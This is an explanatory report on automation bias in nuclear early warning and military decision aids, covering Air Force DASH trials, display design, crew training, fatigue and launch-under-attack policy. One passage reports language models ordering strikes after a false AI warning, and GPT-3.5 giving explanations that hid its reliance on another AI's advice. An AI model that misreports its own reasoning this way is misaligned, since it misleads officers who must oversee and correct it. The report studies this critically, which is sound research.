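Participants also worried that if an AI gave a low probability of war, leaders might feel safe enough to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided. Some participants noted that graphs and confidence intervals made the AI's output look rigorous even when nobody understood how it had reached its conclusion. People who spoke confidently or seemed to have technical expertise tended to gain authority in the groups, so an AI's conclusion could become more persuasive if a confident colleague repeated it.

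A workshop like this can show how knowledgeable people reason about a crisis and suggest effects for researchers to test, but it can't show how common those effects are. Pogrebna and Paul report no error rates, and many of the participants' comments were about what real leaders might do, not what they themselves had done. The organisers had asked participants to look for bias, so they were likely to find some. Every group also went through the rounds in the same order, so any improvement in the third round could have come from practice rather than the automated warnings.

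### The US Air Force's trials of AI-generated plans

The US Air Force has tested software that recommends what to do. Its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) compared military personnel with AI tools, some of which software teams had built within a week or two. The tools proposed alternative plans, known as courses of action, for conventional tasks such as choosing weapons for a target or moving aircraft from a damaged base.

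| Trial in 2025 | People alone | AI tools | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Slower | People using the tools decided seven times as fast | Machines made about as many errors as people |
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accuracy about equal to people's; one tool's recommendations were 70% valid |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 48% of people's plans were viable, against 97% for the best tool |

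The figures for the first trial come from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics professionals. The second trial's accuracy results come from the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, and its times come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The figures for the third come from Henley's Air Force article in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

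The Air Force reported all of these results itself. The team developing its new battle-management system led the second and third trials, in partnership with an Air Force research unit, the 711th Human Performance Wing. In DASH 2, the wing collected data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork. The people reporting the results therefore had an interest in the programme's success. Some of the figures were also preliminary.

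The comparison in DASH 3 is less impressive than it looks because the 97 per cent figure is for the best tool, while the 48 per cent is for people in general. Seven teams took part, but the public accounts do not give a figure for the average tool. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, described other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, and one participant had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The company with the best tool also carefully converted the briefing documents into a form its software could use.

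For nuclear decisions, the main gap is that the published results of the DASH 2 trial omit the share of faulty AI plans that people caught, which determines whether human review works. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the AI's plans in the trial would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as not allowing for the right sensor in certain weather. He concluded that a human would still have to make sure the plans were viable.

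The speed of AI tools makes their recommendations harder to review. According to the Department of War, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour for about 20 problems. A person reviewing one tool's solutions in the same time would have less than 0.6 seconds for each. Even a short list needs checking. If each plan had a 97 per cent chance of being viable, and errors were independent, a set of ten would have about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one faulty plan.

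Similar software could give STRATCOM's commander more options to present to the president, but in Blair's timetable the commander has only about one minute to describe them. Software that wrote plans in seconds would help only if the staff used the time saved to check the plans.

Participants came to trust the tools more during DASH 3. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, told Henley that some of the AI's answers were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Using an imperfect plan as a starting point is sensible when there is time to improve it. But growing trust does not show that people got better at finding faults in the AI's answers. In the North Korea experiment, the participants with the most reason to trust the AI were the most likely to follow its false warning.

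The trials continued in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force again observed faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covers another trial in September.

### When a language model gives the advice

The student who ran the North Korea experiment also put two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, through the five crises ten times under each of the three conditions. Without AI advice, neither model ordered a strike in the fifth crisis. When the advising AI had always been right before giving its false warning, GPT-3.5 ordered a strike in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four.

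GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both rated the risk higher than people did in three of the five crises. GPT-3.5 tended to order a strike once it rated the risk at about 54 per cent, compared with about 61 per cent for GPT-4 and for people. Two systems could therefore give an official different advice about the same evidence, even if they rated the risk the same.

GPT-3.5's explanations were misleading as well. For five of its nine strikes, the explanation left out the other AI's advice and instead described the warning data as dangerous. An officer reading one of these could think that the model had found separate evidence of an attack, but it had ordered no strikes when given the same data without the advice. If a warning centre used one AI to detect attacks and a language model to summarise the situation, the two might agree only because the language model had copied the detection AI.

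These are small samples from old models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and current models may be more cautious or more aggressive, so the strike rates are a poor guide to what a system in use today would recommend. Copied conclusions are likely to remain a problem, because they can occur whenever one system uses another's output.

### What the studies varied and what they held constant

| Study | Time | Fatigue | Stress or workload |
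|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea experiment | Same limit for everyone | Not varied | Not varied |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 10 or 7 seconds, combined with other changes | Not varied | Not varied separately |
| Kahn and colleagues | Main comparison used only the easier rounds | Not varied | Not varied |
| European Leadership Network workshop | Time pressure throughout | Not varied | More confusing information from the second round |
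| DASH 3 | One hour for the problems | Not varied | Organisers put all the operators under stress |

Horowitz and Kahn came closest to testing a deadline. Participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and about 4 points after human advice. The harder rounds gave participants less time and a more heavily obscured aircraft, and always came after the easier ones, so the increase could be due to the deadline, the poorer view, tiredness or boredom with the survey, or a mixture of these. The increase was also about the same for both kinds of adviser, so it is not evidence that pressure makes people favour AI advice over human advice.

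In DASH 3, Ohlund wanted the operators to feel that they had to decide immediately. This made the trial more realistic, but without a calmer comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the operators' high failure rate came from stress and how much from unfamiliar problems.

Researchers could test time pressure directly by repeating the North Korea experiment with two different time limits, but they would need many more people. If a shorter limit raised the strike rate among people with a previously reliable AI from 31 to 45 per cent, researchers would need about 185 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, compared with 35 in the original experiment.

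## Designing the recommendation and the display

In many of the experiments described so far, the aid showed its conclusion immediately, and people decided how much of the data to check. Designers can change when the conclusion appears, what appears beside it and how much of the task the software does. Explanations and confidence scores are popular remedies, but in recent experiments they have done little overall to help people catch bad advice. Asking people for their own judgement first looks more promising, but the evidence for it is indirect.

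### Explaining the recommendation

Researchers call an aid transparent if it shows how it reached its advice. Tatasciore and Loft tested whether transparency could make up for a short deadline. Participants chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, and had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's recommendation. They used the advice more accurately when it came with a fuller explanation. The shorter deadline made them less accurate, even with the fuller explanation.

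Later experiments with a very similar task illustrate such an explanation. Each vehicle had scores for speed, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and conditions such as rain along the route changed these scores. A basic display showed how much weight the aid gave to each score. A fuller one added bar charts of the aid's calculations, including the conditions it had taken into account. If the aid had left rain out of its calculations, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart, so participants could catch the mistake by comparing the two.

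In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled the results of six experiments that compared a basic display with one giving a fuller explanation. With the fuller display, people accepted more of the right recommendations, decided faster and found the work less demanding. But they rejected no more of the wrong ones, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid. In one experiment, they accepted 92 per cent of right recommendations with the fuller display and 88 per cent with the basic one.

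An explanation of this kind would therefore make a warning crew less likely to dismiss a real attack, but no better at spotting a false alarm. More detail might not help either, since a review by Australia's defence research agency, DST Group (2017), found that too much of this information could make operators perform worse.

Designers could let operators open the explanation only when they want it. Tatasciore and colleagues tried this with 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another. The students opened the explanation on about 40 per cent of missions. In the first experiment, they opened it more often on missions they had rated as harder, but a larger financial penalty for mistakes made no clear difference. About one student in five never opened it. Having the choice did not make the students more accurate than either fixed display did.

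In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) explained an aid to students before the task began. The students steered a simulated ship away from a collision and had eight seconds to act on the aid's advice. In an earlier experiment with a similar aid, students had followed the advice 71 per cent of the time, although it was right 87 per cent of the time. They were especially likely to reject advice that broke a navigation rule they had learned. The researchers made the aid take the rule into account and told the students about this. The students then followed the advice more often and avoided collisions more safely.

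The explanation may not have caused all of the improvement, because the researchers also changed the advice. But if a crew learns the explanation in advance, they don't have to spend time reading it before the deadline, which is a good reason to prefer this to a long explanation on the screen.

### How much the software does

Warning software could have increasing degrees of automation, from only classifying a track, to suggesting a confidence level for the crew to report, to drafting the whole report. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared three degrees of automation using the same simulated life-support system as the Berlin experiment on sleep loss. Each of 42 students worked with one aid for two hours. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

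| What the aid did | Average time to identify a fault | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 s | 6 of 14 |
| Also listed the actions to take | 28.5 s | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried them out once the student agreed | 20.9 s | 5 of 14 |

Of another 14 students who had no aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. All three aids therefore made students much worse at identifying the one fault the aids got wrong, although they improved performance on the others.

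The most automated aid saved students about eight seconds per fault, but they checked the most complex diagnoses less thoroughly. They tended to look at the readings and skip the test actions that would have distinguished one fault from another. They were also the only aided group that did not get better at stabilising the system by hand.

The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. With groups this small, the true rates for the second and third aids could differ by about 50 percentage points in one direction or 20 in the other. Manzey and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments in which the degree of automation did matter. In Sarter and Schroeder's study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft under time pressure, wrong information did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified the type of icing. Rovira and colleagues found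 that wrong advice in simulated command decisions was most harmful when the aid recommended one specific choice.

These results modestly favour warning software that classifies a track but leaves the confidence level to the crew. Letting the software draft the report as well would save time, but partly because the crew would check less.

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the most automated aid. Half saw it make a mistake at the start. When it made a mistake later, two of these 44 followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Students who saw the early failure regained much of their trust over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking almost everything. A display might preserve some of this caution by listing the aid's known errors beside its conclusion, though reading about a failure may have less effect than seeing one.

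### Raw data beside the conclusion

Students in both experiments could open every reading they needed to test a diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues found that 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment had opened all of these readings. When the numbers did not fit the diagnosis, students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it moved on at their normal pace.

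In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked students what they had seen. Five students had opened all the necessary readings and still followed the wrong diagnosis, and four of them could not recall the readings correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it was much too low. They had checked the advice without taking in the evidence against it, which corresponds to a high *f* rather than a high *c* in the earlier calculation.

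A warning display could ask the crew to enter what each satellite shows, such as the number of objects and their direction, so that they are less likely to look at the data without taking it in. None of these experiments tested typed entries, and a hurried officer might type what they expected to see instead of reading the display.

Students completed fewer of the necessary checks when checking took more work. They completed 98 per cent when a fault needed only two readings and 91 per cent when they also had to carry out test actions. Designers should therefore put the few readings most likely to contradict an alert on one screen. The large displays on the Vincennes fell short of this because they left out altitude.

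When a sensor has detected nothing, the screen should also show whether it could have detected the object yet. Otherwise, an empty box labelled "radar" would look the same in the 1979 alarm, when the lack of detections was evidence against an attack, as in Petrov's, when it was too early for radar to detect missiles.

### Graded warnings

The Pentagon's planned software for combining sensor data would attach a confidence score to each alert. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested a simple version of this idea with 131 students doing the uncrewed vehicle task. The aid was right 75 per cent of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the researchers explained that these meant 90 and 60 per cent. Everyone had up to 25 seconds to decide.

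When the grade showed that the aid was only somewhat confident, the students took longer and rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong. When it showed high confidence, they accepted more of both. These effects cancelled out, so students who saw the grades were no more accurate overall than those who didn't. In signal detection terms, the grades shifted the students' threshold for accepting advice but didn't improve their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

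Even perfect use of the grades would have improved the students' accuracy only slightly. By signal detection theory, a person who is right 80 per cent of the time alone, and whose errors are independent of the aid's, would be right about 84 per cent of the time if they combined their own evidence with the aid's advice optimally and knew only its overall reliability. If they also saw the grades, they would be right about 86 per cent of the time. The experiment could have missed a two-point gain, so it does not show that grades are useless.

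Grades are more useful the more sharply they separate good advice from bad. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe an experiment in which McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots a continuously updated graph of an aid's confidence. The aid was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25 per cent when it was low. Pilots who saw the graph were less likely to follow wrong advice. Some rejected all low-confidence advice, which worked well overall but meant they also rejected some correct advice.

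Other researchers have found benefits from graded alarms when people had a second task to do, perhaps because busy people need a quick guide to which alarms need attention. But confidence ratings brought no benefit under the eight-second limit in Pharmer and colleagues' ship simulation, so designers can't rely on grades to help when time is short.

A missile-warning score also has to match the probability of an attack in service. Suppose developers test an aid on recordings in which half of the events are attacks, and 95 per cent of the events it scores at 95 per cent are attacks. If only one suspicious event in 100,000 is an attack in service, about one in 5,300 events with that score would be an attack. Describing the evidence, for example as "one satellite, no second sensor yet", would avoid giving the crew a percentage that depends on an unknown rate of attacks.

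### Judging before seeing the advice

Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments offered only indirect evidence that looking at the data first protects people under a short deadline. In the first of two more recent experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues gave students six seconds to look at each mission before the aid's advice appeared. The students saw the priorities and the conditions along the routes, but not the vehicles' scores, and then rated how hard the mission looked. The fuller explanation did not improve their overall accuracy as it had in earlier studies. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the preview may have weakened the explanation's benefit, but they had also mixed the basic and fuller displays together. The students never had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, so the experiment cannot show whether committing first protects people from bad advice.

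Advice shown at the start can make it harder to reach the opposite answer, as it did in the air traffic experiment by Strickland and colleagues. This is the main argument for having a crew record its own judgement first. The commander would then have an assessment that the software had not influenced, and could compare it with the crew's final report even if the crew later changed its mind.

One objection is that people may become attached to their first answer. A crew that had recorded "no threat" might defend it against a correct warning, so a measure meant to prevent overreliance would cause underreliance. Another is that a good aid may be more accurate than a hurried crew, so hiding its conclusion wastes useful information. Designers can reduce both problems by keeping the first judgement brief, making it easy to revise and showing the software's conclusion soon afterwards. They can also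 leave the alert visible and hide only the software's classification.

### Displays that adapt to a tired operator

A display could also change when an operator seems tired, for example by simplifying or slowing the task. Honn, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance during a Change Signal Task*, tested whether one kind of adaptation still worked after sleep loss. Of 26 healthy adults, 13 stayed awake for 62 hours and the others slept normally.

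Participants had one second to press a key matching the direction of an arrow. In a third of the trials, a second arrow then appeared, pointing the other way, and they had to follow that one instead. The task was harder if the second arrow came later. In the easier version, the computer lengthened the delay by 2 milliseconds after each correct response to a second arrow and shortened it by 50 after each error. If *e* is the error rate, the delay should settle where these changes balance:

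2 × (1 − e) = 50 × e

This gives an error rate of about 4 per cent. In practice, rested people made errors on 7 to 11 per cent of these trials. Sleep-deprived people made errors on about 20 per cent, even though the computer had made the task much easier for them. On more than a quarter of the trials, the delay was already at its minimum, so the computer could not shorten it further to make the task easier.

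Most of the extra errors were failures to respond in time. This suggests that simplification has limits, because someone whose attention lapses for a second can miss even an easy signal. Honn and colleagues analysed only the daytime sessions, so the figures exclude performance in the middle of the night. The task also had no decision aid, and its one-second limit was much shorter than a warning crew's deadline.

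The computer in this experiment reacted to errors, which it could count because it had every right answer. A warning centre often won't have the right answer until later, so its software might have to estimate fatigue from hours awake, eye movements or heart rate. If crews were seriously impaired on one shift in ten, and the software correctly classified 90 per cent of impaired crews and 90 per cent of fit ones, half of the crews it flagged as impaired would be fit.

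If the display then gave flagged crews more automation, many fit crews flagged by mistake would do less independent checking. The added automation might not help tired crews either, since tired students in the Berlin experiment checked the aid more thoroughly than rested ones. The opposite mistake, classifying an impaired crew as fit, could give commanders false confidence in that crew's report.

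A single fatigue score may also be too simple, because two equally tired officers could need different help. While the people who later lost sleep were still rested, one underlying factor accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in their performance. After they lost sleep, two factors were important, one related mainly to wrong responses and the other mainly to missing responses.

It would be safest to use such an estimate only to add a check, such as asking a second officer to read the data. A wrong estimate would then waste some time, but no one would lose information or control.

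### A warning display with four minutes left

Suppose a satellite warning crew has four minutes left to report no, medium or high confidence in an attack, about a minute more than in Blair's timetable. The display below applies the choices above to one event. The first five seconds match the maximum processing time in the Pentagon's call for proposals. The other times are assumptions for a rested crew.

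| What the display shows | What the crew does | Seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert, its time and its location, but no classification | Turns to the event | 5 | Indirect evidence that early advice weakens checks |
| Which sensors are working, which could have seen the object and which did | Notes what is missing | 10 | Inference from past false alarms |
| Raw data from each satellite, shown separately | Enters the number of objects and their direction | 60 | Inference from students who looked without seeing |
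| Three confidence levels, with none preselected | Records a first judgement | 15 | Indirect evidence from luggage and air traffic tasks |
| The software's classification, the data it used and its known errors | Compares it with the first judgement | 10 | Evidence that explanations help people accept good advice; listing errors is an inference |
| Any reading on which the crew and software disagree | Checks that reading again | 45 | Inference |
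| Both judgements, with the final answer still blank | Chooses a confidence level and reports it | 20 | Mixed evidence on degree of automation |

The whole sequence takes 165 seconds and leaves 75 in reserve. The software's classification and any confidence score stay hidden for the first 90 seconds, or until the crew has recorded its judgement. If the crew hasn't recorded one after two minutes, the classification should appear anyway, because a slow crew might otherwise never see a correct warning. The report should then note that the crew saw the classification before judging.

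Recording the first judgement takes only 15 seconds, about 6 per cent of the four minutes. Reading the raw data takes much longer, but a crew would need to do that for any independent check. If time runs out while the crew and the software disagree, the display should send both judgements and mark the disagreement as unresolved. Sending the software's answer by default would discard the crew's judgement when it matters most.

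If a tired crew took 16 per cent longer on its part of the work, as in the Berlin experiment, the sequence would take 191 seconds. A 50-second phone call would then use up the remaining time. With only three minutes, a rested crew would finish with 15 seconds to spare, but a tired one would be 11 seconds late. Limiting the second look at the data to 30 seconds would cut the tired crew's total to about 173 seconds. Simulator tests could replace these assumed times with measured ones, and show whether crews using this display accepted fewer false alarms without rejecting more real attacks.

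The sequence would be hard to use for every launch in a busy period. On a quiet shift with 20 launches, it would take 55 minutes, which is feasible and would give the crew practice. With 300 launches in a day, it would take almost 14 hours. Requesting a first judgement only for launches that the software had classified as threats would save time, but the request itself would reveal the classification. To prevent this, the display would also have to request a first judgement for a random selection of launches classified as harmless.

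## Designing the crew, its training and its decision time

A display can show an officer contrary evidence, but the officer still has to look at it, understand it and have time to act on it. Training, crewing and rosters affect how well officers check a warning, and launch policy largely determines how much time they have to check it.

### Practising with an aid that fails

People who use reliable automation gradually learn not to check it. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes this as a loop. Each correct answer raises an operator's trust, so the operator checks a little less. Because the aid is usually right, nothing goes wrong, and the operator learns that checking less saves effort. Noticing a failure breaks the loop. But operators who have stopped checking may not notice one, so trainers need to stage failures and tell operators which ones they missed.

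*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested such training with 23 engineering students, using the same kind of simulated life-support system as the Berlin sleep-loss experiment. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For about half of them, the aid also failed to report two of ten faults during training, and the experimenter gave them feedback on the faults they had detected. The others trained with an aid that made no mistakes. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another, and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

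| | Only warned about failures | Also experienced missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The groups were small, but chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one for the first missed fault. By the second missed fault, students who had only received a warning did almost as well as the others, so they seem to have learned the same lesson from a single failure during the test. Crews at a warning centre need to learn it before their software misses a real attack.

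The training did not help with wrong diagnoses. About three quarters of the students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper with the opposite result. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful when the aid reported nothing wrong. A crew that practised only rejecting false alarms might therefore get no better at noticing a missile that the software had discarded.

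Crews also need practice with correct warnings that look implausible. In the North Korea experiment, people who had seen the AI fail once mostly resisted its later false warning, but they may simply have learned to ignore the AI.

In the 88-student experiment described earlier, Reichenbach and colleagues found that the extra checking after an early failure did not fade significantly over a two-hour session. A warning crew might go years without seeing a serious failure, and these experiments do not show whether the effect would last that long.

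The vessel-classification experiments give a rough idea of how quickly trust could recover. One group of students had a slow learning rate of 0.03. At that rate, 23 correct answers in a row would halve the gap between a person's estimate of the aid's reliability and 100 per cent. A satellite crew that saw six to 20 launches per shift could reach that number in two to four shifts. If checking declined as trust recovered, the benefit of training would fade within days. However, checking did not decline in this way in the two-hour experiment, so the right interval for refresher training is unknown.

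Warning centres could instead stage failures during normal shifts. Airport software does something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage. But the 1979 alarm began when a simulated attack reached NORAD's live display, so someone would have to stop staged reports from reaching other command posts without blocking real ones. Crews might also come to assume that every alarming event was staged, and an officer who had seen 120 staged attacks and no real ones in ten years would have good reason to.

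Staged failures could also show whether an officer was ready for duty. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends qualification standards for how well users understand an automated system. To be 95 per cent confident that an officer catches at least 90 per cent of staged failures, trainers would need to see the officer catch 29 in a row. At one a month, this would take almost two and a half years. Testing in a simulator would be faster, but officers would expect failures there.

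### Two people at one screen

In Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 48 students working alone and 48 pairs did a simplified flying task. An aid prompted them to respond to gauges and map positions. The researchers told participants that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals, and displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction did not help either. What participants learned beforehand made some difference.

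| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Participants could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Participants must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Participants must check, and learned how people over-rely on aids | 2.59 |

Learning about overreliance made participants less prone to it, but they still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as before. This is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

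The experiment made it harder for the second person to help, because the co-pilots had to do multiplication problems while watching the display. Warning officers have other duties too, but a crew could assign one officer only to check. Skitka also describes a parallel NASA study in which two-person crews of trained pilots made the same kinds of error. That study had no pilots working alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot reduced errors.

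Pairs may not do better partly because people often make less effort when they share responsibility. In an experiment that Skitka cites, people watched for brief flashes on a screen, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

Two officers who look at the same processed picture are not independent checks, even if both work hard. In the earlier illustrative calculation, one officer who checked every alert confirmed 94 of 100 attacks and 500 of about 10,000 false alarms. The table adds a second officer with the same error rates. In the last row, four fifths of each officer's errors come from faults in the picture that would mislead anyone.

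| Who must confirm the warning | Attacks confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Chance that a confirmed warning is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 94 | 500 | 16% |
| Both officers, with independent errors | 89 | 25 | 78% |
| Either officer, with independent errors | 99 | 975 | 9% |
| Both officers, sharing most of their errors | 93 | 401 | 19% |

Requiring two independent officers to agree would make a confirmed warning about five times as likely to be real as one confirmed by a single officer, but the pair would also miss five more attacks. If the two officers make mostly the same errors, the second adds very little.

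A warning centre could make the checks more independent by giving the second officer raw data from a different satellite and hiding the software's classification and the first officer's answer. Radar would still be a better check once it was available. The rule that two people must act together to launch a missile prevents one person from launching alone, but does not check whether the warning behind the order is correct.

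The second officer should also tell the first what the other data show. Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer and an aircraft's gauges disagreed about which engine had failed. When the students knew how reliable each source was, they generally chose the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. People may therefore follow bad automated advice mainly because they do not check other sources, though real crews would have less time and other work to do.

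### Making officers answer for their checks

Officers might also check more carefully if they expect to have to explain their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students used an aid to identify targets. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable.

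Results from pilots are less clear. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a flight simulator. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same relationship among students and commercial pilots. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, so these findings don't show that feeling accountable improves checking.

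How officers are held accountable can also affect their reliance on AI. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, point out that an officer who wrongly overrides an AI may take the blame personally, while one who follows bad advice can blame the AI. An officer who expected punishment only for missing an attack would have a similar incentive to relay every alarm. Supervisors could reduce both incentives by judging officers on whether they examined the right data and recorded their confidence honestly, even if their answer was wrong.

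### Rosters, naps and fatigue forecasts

Managers can do most about fatigue before a shift begins. They can keep start times steady, leave enough time for sleep before night shifts, and avoid scheduling handovers in the early morning, when the body clock makes people least alert. In a crisis, they can also replace crews before they have been awake all night, but only if enough rested people are available.

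Fatigue models can help managers compare rosters. Many build on the two-process model, which the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. It combines the body clock with a pressure to sleep that rises while a person is awake and falls during sleep. With commonly used values, the pressure after *t* hours of sleep is:

pressure before sleep × e^(−t/4.2)

By this formula, a 30-minute nap would remove about 11 per cent of sleep pressure, a two-hour nap 38 per cent and eight hours of sleep 85 per cent. These percentages do not directly measure improvements in decisions, and they do not account for sleep inertia.

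An officer who has just woken from a nap should not be the one to assess a warning in three minutes. If each officer took a two-hour nap and then half an hour to recover, keeping two alert officers on watch throughout an eight-hour night shift would require three officers instead of two, because one of them would be napping or recovering for seven and a half of those hours. Naps before the shift would require fewer officers, but managers have less control over whether officers sleep at home.

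These models are better at comparing groups than at predicting how one person will perform on a given night. They usually estimate sleep from a roster or a wrist monitor, and people vary widely in how badly the same loss of sleep affects them. Suppose a model correctly predicts that one roster will slow officers' checks by an average of 10 per cent and another by 16 per cent. If individual results vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and we pick one officer at random from each roster, the officer on the worse roster will have slowed down more only about two thirds of the time. The forecast would be a good reason to choose the better roster, but it would be weak evidence that a particular officer was fit for duty.

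Most models also predict alertness or reaction time instead of reliance. Low alertness would have been a poor measure of overreliance for both the Berlin students and the naval operators, since neither group clearly followed bad advice more often when tired.

No roster can ensure that a president is awake when a warning arrives. Awake and rested advisers could check the evidence and prepare the briefing, but the president would still have to decide soon after waking, unless the decision could wait.

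### Does faster analysis give leaders more time?

Amoroso and colleagues argue that the extra decision time supporters hope to gain from faster AI analysis in early warning is an illusion, because people would need time to check the AI's output. An AI with an excellent average record can still be wrong about a particular warning, make mistakes that a person would easily avoid, or reach its conclusion in a way that nobody can follow. They argue that people must check every detection because one false detection could start a nuclear war, and this checking could use up all the time saved.

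Their argument shows only that AI might not save time. Crews already spend time checking warnings, and software could speed up part of that work by finding the relevant data. The display sequence proposed earlier would save a rested crew only 15 seconds of its three minutes, but a crew that passed on the software's answer without checking it could report almost three minutes sooner. Most of the time AI could save would therefore come out of the time crews now have for checking.

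Faster software also can't make the radars detect a missile before it comes into view. The table shows what could happen if the crew reported two minutes earlier than in Blair's timetable and each following step up to the briefing also came earlier. In each case, the president must decide by minute 17.

| | Briefing ends | Radar data available by then | Time left for the president |
|---|---|---|---|
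| Blair's timetable | Minute 10 | Only just beginning | 7 minutes |
| Crew reports two minutes earlier | Minute 8 | None | 9 minutes |
| Crew reports earlier, but the recommendation waits for radar | Minute 12 | Up to 2 minutes of data | 5 minutes |

The president would gain two minutes in the second case, but would hear the recommendation before any radar data arrived. An early alert could still be useful if it gave the president and advisers time to join the call and the recommendation came later, when there was better evidence.

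Commanders might also respond to faster analysis by allowing less time for each decision. Amoroso and colleagues discuss reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call on Israel's use of AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources said the number of targets produced had risen from 50 a year to 100 a day, and reviewers felt their superiors judged them by how many they produced. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The Israeli military has disputed the reports. If the sources were right, the pressure came from the organisation rather than from an incoming attack.

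Nuclear planners could do the same by treating the software's speed as the new standard for crews. According to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), STRATCOM's commander said in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. The association's director, Daryl Kimball, warned that the speed AI makes possible could endanger human oversight of decisions and the plans behind them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects the risks of much faster nuclear decisions to outweigh the benefits.

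There is no public evidence of how AI has changed the time allowed for nuclear decisions, so any claim about its effect is a prediction. Commanders could prevent one loss of decision time by guaranteeing warning crews their three minutes, however fast the software becomes. They could also require that the recommendation be delayed until the radars have had a chance to detect the attack, but a plan to launch before impact limits this delay.

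### Ending reliance on launch before impact

Some reformers want the United States to remove launch under attack from its war plans. Others would also retire the silo missiles, which a president would most fear losing by waiting. Under either proposal, the president could wait to see whether warheads exploded. That evidence wouldn't depend on missile-warning software, but it would come only after people had died.

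Suppose the president would retaliate against a real attack in any case, so launching early would only save missiles that would otherwise be lost. Launching before impact would then be better than waiting only if:

p ÷ (1 − p) > W ÷ L

Here *p* is the probability that the attack is real, *W* is the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake, and *L* is the harm from losing the missiles. If a mistaken war were ten times as bad as losing the missiles, the president would need to be more than 91 per cent sure that the attack is real, and if it were 100 times as bad, more than 99 per cent sure.

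Defenders of launch under attack reply that waiting leaves the silos vulnerable, along with the leaders and communications needed to order a response. They also argue that an enemy who knew the United States would wait might be more tempted to attack. The formula leaves out this effect on deterrence because it covers only the decision after a warning arrives.

Reformers point out that submarines at sea could still retaliate. In Blair's timetable, submarines launch after the first impacts anyway. This argument is strong as long as submarines stay hidden and can receive orders. Shanahan warns that AI that can reliably locate them could undermine confidence in a country's ability to retaliate. The case for waiting therefore depends partly on investing in submarines and in communications that would survive an attack.

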